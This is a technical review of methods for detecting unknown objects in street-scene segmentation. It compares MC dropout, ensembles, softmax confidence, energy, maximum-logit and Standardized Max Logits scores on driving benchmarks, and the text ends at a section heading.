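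DeVries and Taylor found that pixel-level uncertainty maps from MC dropout were about as useful as those from MSP. They gave a second network the skin image, the predicted outline of the lesion and an uncertainty map, and trained it to predict how well the outline matched an expert's. The second network detected failed outlines with an AUROC of 88.1% using MC dropout maps, 88.4% using MSP maps and 79.8% without a map. MC dropout's twenty passes therefore brought no clear gain over MSP's single pass. This result is consistent with the twenty passes mostly agreeing, but DeVries and Taylor did not measure that agreement, and their images contained no unknown objects.

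### Doubt about weights and distance from the data

Epistemic uncertainty is high where different weights that fit the training data give different predictions. But an input can be unlike anything in that data and still get the same prediction from all those weights. For example, networks that have learned to label flat grey areas between two kerbs as road might all label a flat grey box there as road too. Even uncertainty computed from an exact Bayesian posterior would then miss the box. This argument is sound in principle, but it does not show how often real objects are missed for this reason.

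In small regression problems, exact or nearly exact Bayesian methods become less certain away from the data, while MC dropout often does not. Djupskås and colleagues fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the middle of the input range. They compared a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled from an estimated posterior, and an MC dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The first two became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, whereas MC dropout's predictions had roughly the same spread everywhere. In a two-dimensional test with a hole in the training data, the MC dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its spread was no larger there than outside. MC dropout therefore failed in these tests because it approximates uncertainty about the weights poorly.

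Foong et al. (2019) prove a related limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. On some simple datasets, MC dropout in these networks cannot both fit well-separated clusters confidently and be less certain between them. The proof does not cover deep segmentation networks.

Gal and Ghahramani had obtained a more favourable result. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions beyond the end of the record. The spread grew with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, but stayed bounded in those with tanh units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range. The proof by Foong and co-authors concerns the space between clusters, so this result does not contradict it. The result does conflict with that of Djupskås and colleagues, who found a flat spread beyond the ends of their data,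 though with much smaller networks. Djupskås and colleagues concede that rejecting the method outright would take further experiments.

Even the favourable result offers little help in detecting a sofa on a road. Far from the training data, the logits of a ReLU classifier's masked copies spread apart, but they also grow, which pushes the softmax towards certainty, as in the theorem by Hein and colleagues. If the same class has the highest logit in every copy, the mutual information approaches zero while the logits continue to spread. In any case, a sofa on a road is not far from the training data in the sense used in this experiment.

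### The dropout rate

A Bayesian posterior normally narrows as evidence accumulates, but Osband argued in a 2016 note that the spread from dropout need not. Osband and colleagues later corrected a derivation in that note but kept its conclusion. They prove that duplicating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, though they admit that this case is "somewhat contrived", since new data does not consist of copies.

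Their analysis of a very simple network shows the problem more directly. The network estimates an average by summing d equal weights, and dropout switches each one off with probability r. Over all masks, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the estimate satisfy

σ / μ = √(r / (d(1 − r)))

The formula does not include the number of training examples, so with 100 weights and a dropout rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is 10% of the mean whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million. Osband and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units on increasing amounts of data, and its dropout spread did not converge either.

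Defenders of MC dropout accept part of this criticism. Gal and Ghahramani found that networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same spread by the end of training, which suggests that the weights can compensate for the rate. But Gal, Hron and Kendall concede that this has limits, because a network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the data.

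Their solution, Concrete Dropout, learns each layer's dropout rate during training. It replaces the on-off masks with continuous values between 0 and 1, so that ordinary gradient methods can adjust the rate. An extra term in the training objective favours rates near 0.5, with less influence as the number of examples grows. In a test on points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty also fell. Osband and colleagues respond that learning the rate improves the approximation as data accumulates but does not guarantee how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

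Gal and colleagues also tested Concrete Dropout on pixel-level segmentation, using a DenseNet and the CamVid road scenes. Learning the dropout rate brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed accuracy. With several passes, the learned rate gave an mIoU of 67.4%, compared with 67.2% for a hand-chosen rate of 0.2. These results concern known classes, so they do not show whether a learned rate helps detect unknown objects.

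The dropout rate may matter less for anomaly detection than for decisions that depend on the size of the uncertainty, because average precision and FPR95 depend only on how the pixels are ranked. If a higher rate doubled the mutual information at every pixel, neither metric would change. An unsuitable rate hurts detection only if it causes normal pixels to rank above anomalous ones, and neither the regression tests nor the CamVid test measured that.

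The dropout rate is also part of the dispute over whether MC dropout is Bayesian. Le Folgoc and colleagues call the method "essentially non-Bayesian", partly because users choose the rate by hand, for instance to maximise accuracy. They argue that it amounts to adopting a different prior, under which many weights are expected to be zero, and then crudely approximating the result. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, had already offered an interpretation using spike-and-slab priors, which also allow a weight to be exactly zero. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, credits MC dropout with simplicity and the ability to scale to large networks, but describes a stronger Bayesian justification as an important research aim.

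Settling this dispute would not show whether the score finds unknown objects. The score could still rank the pixels well if dropout approximates the posterior poorly, and a model with the exact posterior could still label the sofa a car.

### Dropout in convolutional layers

Another possible explanation is that when dropout removes one unit in a convolutional network, its neighbours can largely replace it. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position. Each unit in the next layer adds up the values in a small window across all the maps, and neighbouring positions often carry similar information.

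The formula for the simple network gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. A window of 3×3 positions over 256 maps contains 2,304 inputs. If they all contributed equally, a dropout rate of 0.5 would give their sum a standard deviation of only 2.1% of its mean. Switching off whole maps at random would remove nine inputs at a time and raise the standard deviation to 6.3%.

Real inputs differ in size and sign. Where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the same masks can change the sum by a large fraction, and later layers can amplify the change. The calculation therefore makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it. The CamVid test weakly supports it, since averaging several dropout passes at the hand-chosen rate raised the mIoU only from 67.1% to 67.2%. But mIoU barely changes when the passes disagree on only a few pixels, and an unknown object may cover only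 a few.

### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, obtain disagreement from separately trained networks. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) describes the method as relying on the networks' random starting weights. For segmentation, one runs each network on the image, averages the softmax maps, and computes predictive entropy and mutual information using the MC dropout formulas, with one network in place of each pass.

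Separately trained networks each have their own weights, rather than masked copies of one set. One network may learn features that make a sofa look like a car, while another learns features that make it look like a building. If three of five networks give *car* a probability of 0.9 and the other two give *building* 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 going to the other class in each case, the mutual information is 0.355, close to that of the disputed surface in the three-pixel example. This approach requires training and storing several full networks.

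An ensemble can still agree on a wrong label, because its members usually learn from the same images and labels. Osband and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. If the program has never received a reward, all members of the ensemble may predict zero everywhere, even in situations that were not in their training data. Their remedy adds a fixed, randomly generated network to each member and trains only the other part, so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. The members then agree where the training data determines the answer, and the random networks help keep their predictions different elsewhere. In reinforcement learning tests, this remedy outperformed ensembles without the added networks, but Osband and colleagues did not test it on segmentation.

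## Why uncertain pixels are often not anomalous ones

Softmax confidence and MC dropout miss unknown objects that the network labels confidently. They also raise false alarms, because ordinary pixels can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to unknown objects. Mutual information should suppress false alarms caused by ambiguous input. However, it is correctly high for rare classes and unfamiliar places, and flagging those pixels still counts as a false alarm.

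### Borders between known classes

The correct label is partly arbitrary where one class meets another. A pixel at the edge of a tree may contain both leaf and sky, and two annotators will rarely draw the same outline. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) describes this as irreducible data uncertainty and suggests that users may want a segmentation network's uncertainty to rise near these borders.

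Limited resolution also makes pixels near boundaries uncertain. If a network's coarse feature grid has one position for every eight pixels in each direction, the network has to interpolate the pixels in between. Suppose the road logit is 8 higher than the sidewalk logit at one grid position and 8 lower at the next. With linear interpolation, the difference changes by 2 per pixel, so five of the seven pixels in between have an MSP below 0.99, and three of those are below 0.9. Even a perfectly sharp kerb therefore gets a band of uncertain pixels. Real decoders usually narrow this band by adding finer features from earlier layers.

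The anomaly maps in *Anomaly Discovery in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation Comparison Networks* (2021) show MSP giving high anomaly scores to mislabelled pixels near edges, such as the outline of a tree, and to some correctly labelled pixels. In the same comparison, MSP scores the wheels of an anomalous truck as normal. *MetaFusion* (2019), a paper on detecting overlooked objects of rare classes, computes uncertainty separately for the interior and border of each segment because it is typically high at the border.

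The share of the total uncertainty that lies on borders is harder to determine. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) set the MSP threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. This threshold also flagged 45.6% of the normal pixels, including many along borders. On ordinary Cityscapes images, it cut the mIoU from 80.3% to 19.2%, because so many pixels of known classes were counted as unknown. Jung and colleagues do not report what share of the flagged pixels lay on borders, but by a rough calculation, borders probably cannot account for all of them. Normal pixels make up about 81% of the Fishyscapes images, so the false alarms cover about 37% of the image area. If they all lay within eight pixels of a border, a 2048×1024-pixel image would need nearly 50,000 pixels of border, about 24 times the image's width.

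Jung and colleagues also tested a remedy that replaces the scores near borders with those of neighbouring pixels and then smooths the map. It raised MSP's FPR95 by 3.2 points. If borders were the main source of false alarms, FPR95 would be expected to fall. However, the test does not isolate the effect of borders, because small anomalous objects also lie close to a border and the remedy can erase correct detections.

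Mutual information helps at a border only if the passes agree that the pixel is ambiguous. But dropout can shift the predicted border by a pixel or two between passes, so they disagree about the pixels there. The earlier two-class example showed that the same variation in the logits produces far more mutual information when the classes are nearly tied than when every pass is confident. Di Biase and colleagues accept that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty eases the border problem, but add that MC dropout still produces many false positives. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of blood vessels in retinal images, found that MC dropout even spread moderate uncertainty to pixels next to the borders.

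### Distant and thin objects

Most of a small object's pixels lie near its border. A band three pixels wide just inside the outline takes up 12% of a 100×100-pixel object but 84% of a 10×10-pixel one, and a distant pole may be narrower than a single cell of the feature grid. *Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) found that networks tend to be less certain and less accurate on smaller objects with extreme proportions.

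Filtering out small uncertain regions would remove some of these false alarms, but many real obstacles are just as small. Chan and colleagues report that the average obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 0.10% of the image.

Mutual information probably does not help much here. In the retinal images, MC dropout uncertainty was higher around vessels less than two pixels wide, which the network sometimes missed. A thin pole in a street scene poses a similar problem, although the retinal result concerns MC dropout in general, not mutual information specifically.

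### Rare known classes

Training images contain far more road than trains, and Blum and colleagues point out that a softmax classifier implicitly learns how common each class is. If the classifier is less confident on a rare class, a single threshold for all classes will flag real members of that class before unknown objects labelled as a common class. Jung and colleagues found this pattern in Fishyscapes Static, where some unknown objects labelled as road had larger maximum logits than real trains. They measured the maximum logit, so this is only indirect evidence about softmax confidence.

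Mutual information should make this problem worse, because a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be high on a rare class such as trains, and those pixels would still count as false alarms. Neither Jung's nor Blum's team measured mutual information for each class. Rare classes cover few pixels in most scenes, which limits how many false alarms they can cause.

### Unfamiliar roads, weather and places

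Blum and colleagues saw many false positives in Lost and Found images whose scenery differed from Cityscapes, and the segmentation network often mislabelled those scenes too. Their example came from a detector trained on void pixels, but they thought most methods did worse on this dataset than on the synthetic ones because of its visual diversity and the small size of its objects.

Uncertainty about an unfamiliar surface such as cobblestones is epistemic, so mutual information should be high there. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports that when the network processed medical scans from outside its training distribution, its accuracy dropped and both predictive entropy and mutual information rose. Mutual information is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar input, but when it is high across the whole road, it does not locate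 a box lying there.

The benchmark results give mixed evidence on whether this happens in street scenes. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, filmed with the Cityscapes camera setup, Chan and colleagues report similar FPR95 values for MSP (33.2%) and MC dropout (36.0%). On RoadObstacle21, which contains more varied road surfaces, MSP falls to 16.6% while MC dropout rises to 50.6%. Both evaluations cover only the road, so disagreement between passes on unfamiliar surfaces would explain the gap. But on RoadAnomaly21, whose images come from all over the world, MC dropout does slightly better than MSP, at 69.5% against 72.0%. Chan and colleagues blame unfamiliar surfaces only for the poor results of methods that rely on feature statistics from Cityscapes.

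Newer detectors have the same problem. In *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 468 images of anomalous objects, 218 of them in conditions such as rain, fog, snow, darkness and sandstorms. They found that bad weather easily caused false positives in recent detectors, including methods that did well on the established benchmarks. Chan's team had excluded 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather from their experiments because the images differed too much from the training data, so the standard RoadObstacle21 results probably understate the difficulty.

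### Uncertainty maps and unexpected objects

In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), Lis, Nakka and colleagues examined whether uncertain regions match unknown objects. They trained two segmentation networks, Bayesian SegNet and PSPNet, on BDD100K, a large and varied collection of driving images. For Bayesian SegNet, they used the variance of the outputs under dropout as the anomaly score. PSPNet had no dropout layers, so they used the variance across an ensemble of four copies.

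"Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis" tested both scores on the Lost and Found test set and on 60 web images of animals, rocks, lost tyres and other objects on or near roads. According to the paper, uncertain regions "tend not to coincide with unknown objects". Both scores produced many false positives in irrelevant parts of the image, and in one example the dropout score failed to localise the obstacles at all. The paper's own method, which compares the image with a version regenerated from the predicted labels, had a higher AUROC than either score on both datasets.

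Scores rose across the methods when Lis and colleagues restricted the Lost and Found evaluation to the road. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the background, which contains most of a street scene's foliage, poles and distant buildings.

The Lost and Found result may somewhat understate how well uncertainty scores detect anomalies. Lis and colleagues removed 17 frames without annotations but apparently kept the scenes in which children and bicycles count as obstacles. When a network correctly and confidently recognises a child, its low uncertainty counts as a miss. The annotations also leave out unusual objects beside the road, such as a garbage bin, so flagging one counts as a false alarm. The uncertainty scores also did worse than the regeneration method on the 60 web images, which avoid the first problem. Lis and colleagues used variance, so their results do not show how well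 mutual information would have worked.

### Base rates on the road

The rarity of anomalous pixels turns even a moderate false-alarm rate into a very large number of false alarms. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles fill 0.12% of the image pixels and normal road fills 39.08%. The rest is void and does not count. At 95% recall, the precision is

precision = 0.95 × 0.12 / (0.95 × 0.12 + FPR95 × 39.08)

The table applies this formula to an average image of two million pixels, which has 2,400 obstacle pixels and about 782,000 normal road pixels.

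| Score | FPR95 | Obstacle pixels flagged | Road pixels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 16.6% | 2,280 | about 130,000 | 1.7% |
| MC dropout | 50.6% | 2,280 | about 395,000 | 0.6% |

At 95% recall, MSP flags 57 pixels of ordinary road for every obstacle pixel it detects, and MC dropout flags 173. A detector would need an FPR95 of about 0.3% for half of the pixels it flags to be obstacles.

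Some of these false alarms come from pixels whose uncertainty is not especially high. The threshold has to be low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. If the network confidently labels many of those pixels as road, the threshold has to drop below the uncertainty of ordinary asphalt. A high FPR95 can therefore result from missed objects as much as from uncertain borders.

Both methods still perform poorly without the 95% recall requirement, which may be too strict because a driving system might need to detect only part of each obstacle. Chan and colleagues also reported each method's best pixel-level F1, which combines precision and recall, across all thresholds. It was 22.5% for MSP and 8.0% for MC dropout, so no threshold gave MSP both precision and recall above 22.5%.

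*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes high false-positive rates as an obstacle to using pixel-level detectors in practice. It argues that avoiding any false alarm across so many pixels requires far more accurate predictions than making one decision per image. It proposes first checking whether the whole image is unusual.

### Finding mistakes on known classes

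The same uncertainty maps are more useful for finding pixels that the network has mislabelled. An uncertain pixel at the edge of a tree is a false alarm for an anomaly detector, but it is a correct detection for an error detector if the network has mislabelled it.

In Blum and colleagues' misclassification test on difficult driving images, a random score had an AP of 38.9%, which means that the standard network mislabelled about 39% of the evaluated pixels.

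| Score | AP | Maximum J | mIoU of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.4% | 43.6 | 45.5% |
| Softmax entropy | 68.4% | 43.5 | 45.5% |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 70.4% | 40.7 | 30.3% |
| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 73.8% | 41.6 | 30.3% |

Predictive entropy does better than mutual information on both measures. This fits the border explanation, because the aleatoric uncertainty that mutual information removes helps detect errors.

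The higher AP of MC dropout is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dropout network segmented these images much less accurately. More of its pixels were errors, which raises the AP that even random scores would get. J is presumably Youden's index, the largest difference between recall and the false-alarm rate at any threshold, which does not depend on how common the errors are. The softmax scores have a slightly higher J.

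J also suggests that base rates explain much of the contrast between the two tasks. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, MSP detects 95% of the anomalous pixels with a false-alarm rate of 44.8%, so its maximum J is at least 50. By this measure, it separates unknown objects from known ones at least as well as it separates wrong labels from right ones in the misclassification test, yet its AP is only 1.8%. The comparison is rough because the images differ. If 39% of the pixels were targets, a detector with MSP's recall and false-alarm rate on RoadObstacle21 would have a precision of 78% instead of 1.7%.

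Later work also supports using simple scores to find errors, at least in some settings. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared a single ordinary pass with MC dropout and other ways of producing several predictions, using two driving datasets and three versions of a Mask2Former network. The single pass was adequate for some tasks, but multiple predictions significantly improved results under the right conditions. The paper's failure test measures whether an image's overall uncertainty rises with its number of errors. Its test for unknown objects also works on whole images, comparing scenes with and without an added object, so a method can succeed without locating the object.

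Even error detection fails when the network is confidently wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* found that the most common errors in retinal images were at borders, and that these often had high uncertainty. But when the network mistook bright reflections for vessels, uncertainty was usually low, and neither MC dropout nor repeated predictions on rotated and flipped images reliably caught the mistake.

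## Energy and maximum-logit scores

The energy and maximum-logit scores need only a single pass, like softmax confidence, but use the unnormalised logits. On street scenes, they usually give higher average precision than softmax confidence or entropy from the same network, but they don't reduce FPR95 as reliably. It is less obvious why they work, because ordinary training does not directly control the overall level of the logits.

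### Definitions and the link to softmax confidence

The maximum-logit score of Hendrycks and colleagues is the largest logit at a pixel with its sign reversed:

s_max = −max z_c

The maximum-logit anomaly score is high when no known class gets a large logit. Hendrycks et al. proposed it for classifiers with many similar classes, because the largest logit can stay large even when such classes split the softmax probability among them.

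The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits:

E = −log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy score is named after energy-based models, which assign higher numbers to less familiar inputs. Energy is lower than the maximum-logit score by at most log K, where K is the number of classes, so the difference is at most 2.94 with 19 classes. The two scores are almost equal when one logit is much larger than the rest, and energy is about 0.69 lower when two equal logits are much larger than the rest.

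MSP is exp(max z_c) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Taking the logarithm gives

log MSP = max z_c − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) = max z_c + E

Liu and colleagues point out that known inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel in the formula for MSP. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves MSP unchanged because it raises the maximum logit and lowers the energy by the same amount.

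Rearranging the equation gives E = s_max + log MSP. Since log MSP is never positive, a close competitor lowers the energy slightly, making the pixel look more familiar. It also lowers MSP, which makes the pixel look more anomalous under that score. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, describe this as a difference in sign: raising the other logits makes a pixel look more familiar under energy and more anomalous under MSP, and has no effect on the maximum logit.

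The earlier three-pixel example shows the effect:

| Pixel | Logits (car, building, road) | MSP | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known car | (12, 4, 2) | 0.9996 | −12.0 | −12.0 |
| Unknown object | (5, −3, −5) | 0.9996 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Border of car and building | (6, 6, 0) | 0.499 | −6.0 | −6.7 |

Both new scores rank the unknown object as the most anomalous, whereas MSP cannot distinguish it from the car. This ranking depends on the logits, which were chosen to show the mechanism. If the border pixel had logits of (4, 4, 0), its energy would be −4.7, and it would rank as more anomalous than the unknown object.

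Hendrycks and colleagues saw false alarms along borders with both MSP and the maximum logit, but fewer with the maximum logit. They suggest that the largest logit may stay about the same across a border, even as the class it belongs to changes. But it can also drop. Suppose the road logit falls from 12 to 4 between two positions of the feature grid while the sidewalk logit rises from 4 to 12. Linear interpolation makes both logits 8 at the midpoint, so the largest logit drops by 4 there.

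### Does training control the energy?

Adding the same number to every logit at a pixel changes the energy but not the predicted label, the softmax probabilities or the cross-entropy training loss. One could therefore shift a trained network's logits by a different amount at each pixel, so that every sofa had the same energy as familiar objects and energy no longer detected the sofas.

This objection also weakens the claim by Liu and colleagues that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". An energy function E defines a density over inputs proportional to exp(−E), but cross-entropy training fits only the probability of a label given the input, not this density.

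Liu and colleagues partly answer the objection. They argue that once the correct logit dominates the sum of exponentials, each training step that raises it also lowers the energy. Training should therefore give known inputs low energy overall, even though the loss does not fix the level of the logits.

The loss does not constrain a shift common to all of a pixel's logits, but the starting weights and weight decay should limit it. In each training step, the upward push on the correct logit equals the total downward push on the others. In a network with a linear last layer, plain gradient steps therefore leave the sum of the class weights unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it. If that sum starts small, the average logit at each pixel should stay fairly close to zero. This argument is not exact for optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each weight.

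If the average logit is zero, the maximum logit equals the top class's lead averaged over all K classes, counting its lead over itself as zero. The following invented pixels have 19 classes and an average logit of zero:

| Pixel | Logit pattern | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | road 10 above the other 18 | 0.999 | 9.5 | −9.5 |
| Kerb | road and sidewalk tied, 10 above the other 17 | 0.500 | 8.9 | −9.6 |
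| Unknown object | one class 4 above the other 18 | 0.752 | 3.8 | −4.1 |

MSP ranks the kerb as more anomalous than the unknown object, while the maximum logit and energy rank the unknown object first by a wide margin. The logit scores can therefore outperform MSP even without a common shift. MSP depends mainly on the closest competing class, whereas the maximum logit depends on the lead over every class. At a kerb, road has one close competitor but clearly leads the other 17 classes.

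An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this account. They also defined energy with a temperature T, as −T log Σ exp(z_c/T). As T grows, this approaches a constant minus the average logit, so the score increasingly reflects the level common to all the logits. When they raised T from 1 towards 1,000, energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well. This suggests that the average logit carries little information about familiarity, though the experiment used image classifiers, not segmentation networks.

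The maximum logit also works well where training does fix the level of the logits. Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks that label every object in an image, using a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so the loss changes when all the logits shift together. The maximum logit separated familiar images from images of 20 unknown classes with an AUROC of 90.9% for a network trained on Pascal VOC and 90.3% for one trained on COCO, another general-purpose dataset. The average logit reached only 47.9% and 55.5%, close to guessing. Applying a softmax to the outputs and using MSP lowered the AUROC on COCO by 19.6 points, although part of that drop must come from images with several known objects, which share the softmax probability.

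An unknown object may still have low energy if it shares a car's last-layer features. Liu and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning the network with penalties that push known inputs below one energy value and example outliers above another. When they penalised only the gap between the two groups, the gap could stay stable while the energy values drifted. Unlike the plain energy score, this fine-tuning requires outlier images.

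### Results on whole images

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six foreign image collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP wrongly accepted 51.0% of foreign images on average and energy 33.0%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the figures were 80.4% and 73.6%. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and energy had a lower AUROC than MSP on two of the six collections, house numbers and textures.

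The best score varies among newer networks. Shijo and colleagues compared the three scores on classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On ResNet-50d, a convolutional network, MSP had the lowest FPR95, at 77.8%, compared with 80.3% for the maximum logit and 86.1% for energy. On MobileNetV3, energy was best at 64.3% and MSP worst at 75.0%. On the Swin transformer, the maximum logit had the lowest FPR95, at 47.9%, followed by energy at 48.7% and MSP at 54.2%. Across six networks, the maximum logit had a lower average FPR95 than MSP (54.5% against 58.3%) but almost the same AUROC (81.9% against 82.1%).

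These differences may be smaller in street scenes, at least between energy and the maximum logit. With 1,000 classes, the two scores can differ by up to 6.9 for a given input, more than twice the limit for 19 classes. But the ImageNet results show that a score that outperforms MSP on one network may not do so on another.

### Standardized Max Logits

A single threshold on the maximum logit treats all predicted classes alike, although their typical values differ. Jung and colleagues therefore developed Standardized Max Logits (SML), which compares each pixel with training pixels that received the same label. Write L for the maximum logit at a pixel and c for its predicted class. From all training pixels labelled c by the network, SML computes the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the maximum logits. The standardised value is

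S = (L − μ_c) / σ_c

and −S serves as the anomaly score.

Suppose maximum logits average 12 for road and 7 for train, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. An unknown object labelled as road has a maximum logit of 8, and a real train pixel has a maximum logit of 7. The plain maximum logit ranks the train pixel as more anomalous. After standardisation, the unknown object has a value of −2 and the train pixel has a value of 0, which reverses the order.

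Standardisation also removes any logit shift that is the same for every pixel with a given predicted label, because the shift changes L and μ_c equally. It cannot remove a shift that varies among those pixels, so it only partly answers the objection about training.

Two further operations clean up the score map. Border suppression marks all pixels within eight horizontal or vertical steps, counted together, of a pixel with a different predicted label. It replaces each marked pixel's score with the average score of the unmarked pixels in a 3×3 window, then repeats this with distances of six, four and two. This spreads scores from inside the segments towards the border. Dilated smoothing then takes a weighted average over a 7×7 grid of pixels spaced six apart, which covers an area 37 pixels wide.

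Jung and colleagues measured the effect of each step on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images:

| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| SML without further steps | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| SML with border suppression | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| SML with smoothing | 36.0% | 15.7% |
| SML with both | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Standardisation accounts for nearly all the improvement in FPR95. After standardisation, smoothing adds the most to AP, and border suppression adds only 0.6 points of AP on top of smoothing. Smoothing alone slightly worsens FPR95, and Jung and colleagues suggest this may be because it spreads high border scores to neighbouring pixels. These results support the earlier estimate that borders cannot explain most false alarms at 95% recall. Differences between predicted classes seem to matter more.

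The two clean-up steps depend on standardisation. They lowered AP by 1.5 points and raised FPR95 by 2.6 when applied to the plain maximum logit. Averaging neighbouring pixels makes little sense if a value of 8 is low for one predicted class and high for another.

SML also preserves more of the ordinary segmentation. In the test where thresholding MSP reduced mIoU on Cityscapes to 19.2%, thresholding the maximum logit reduced it to 26.2% and thresholding SML to 68.7%. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing can erase obstacles as small as noise, and that the method depends on the distribution of maximum logits in the underlying network.

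### Four scores from the same street-scene network

Comparisons between published methods often mix different networks, which makes it hard to tell whether the score or the network caused an improvement. In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared scores on the same networks, as baselines for their method PEBAL, which fine-tunes with outliers. They used two versions of DeepLabv3+, a convolutional segmentation network, one with a ResNet-101 encoder and one with a WideResNet-38 encoder. Both were already trained on the Cityscapes classes, and none of the scores in the table required changing the networks. The Fishyscapes columns use the public validation images, and the last column uses the 60 web images that Lis and colleagues collected. Each cell gives AP and then FPR95, in percent.

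| Encoder | Score | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static | 60 web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | MSP | 6.0 / 45.6 | 14.2 / 34.1 | 20.6 / 68.4 |
| ResNet-101 | Softmax entropy | 13.9 / 44.9 | 21.8 / 33.7 | 22.4 / 68.2 |
| ResNet-101 | Maximum logit | 18.8 / 38.1 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 24.4 / 64.9 |
| ResNet-101 | Energy | 25.8 / 32.3 | 31.7 / 37.3 | 24.4 / 63.4 |
| ResNet-101 | SML | 36.6 / 14.5 | 48.7 / 16.8 | 25.8 / 49.7 |
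| WideResNet-38 | MSP | 4.6 / 40.6 | 19.1 / 24.0 | 15.7 / 71.4 |
| WideResNet-38 | Softmax entropy | 10.4 / 40.3 | 26.8 / 23.3 | 17.0 / 71.1 |
| WideResNet-38 | Maximum logit | 14.6 / 42.2 | 38.6 / 18.3 | 19.0 / 70.5 |
| WideResNet-38 | Energy | 16.1 / 41.8 | 41.7 / 17.8 | 19.5 / 70.2 |
| WideResNet-38 | SML | 22.7 / 33.5 | 66.7 / 12.1 | 17.5 / 70.7 |

Excluding SML, MSP has the lowest AP in all six comparisons, followed by entropy and then the maximum logit. Energy equals or slightly exceeds the maximum logit in each. Energy's AP is at least twice that of MSP on both Fishyscapes sets. On the web images, where objects vary more in size and type, its gain over MSP is only about four points.

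FPR95 improves less consistently than AP. On Lost and Found with WideResNet-38, energy more than triples MSP's AP but has a slightly worse FPR95. The logit scores evidently move many anomalous pixels to the top of the ranking, which raises AP, but leave others among the ordinary pixels, so catching 95% of the anomalous pixels still requires a very low threshold.

The gap between energy and the maximum logit is less certain for ResNet-101. Tian and colleagues' values for MSP, entropy and the maximum logit match those of Jung and colleagues to the second decimal, so Tian and colleagues may have copied them and computed only energy themselves. A small difference in procedure could then explain part of the seven-point gap in AP on Lost and Found. The two scores perform much more similarly with WideResNet-38, as expected, since their values differ by at most 2.94.

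SML depends more on the dataset. It does best on both Fishyscapes sets, but with WideResNet-38 it falls behind the plain maximum logit on the web images. The drop is far larger on the full Lost and Found test set, where the evaluation covers only the road area. There, with WideResNet-38, Tian and colleagues measured these values:

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 38.2% | 18.6% |
| Softmax entropy | 50.7% | 17.0% |
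| Maximum logit | 65.5% | 15.6% |
| Energy | 66.4% | 15.7% |
| SML | 25.9% | 44.5% |

According to Tian and colleagues, SML does poorly in this test because nearly all the normal pixels are road, so balancing the classes brings no benefit. Standardisation probably also removes a useful signal. If the network labels an obstacle as a rare class with typically low maximum logits, the obstacle stands out from the road before standardisation, but afterwards its logit looks normal for that class. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects results that show a similar pattern. On RoadObstacle21, which also covers only the road, SML has an AP of 3.4% and MSP 15.7%, though the collected results come from different networks.

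### Other test sets and a transformer

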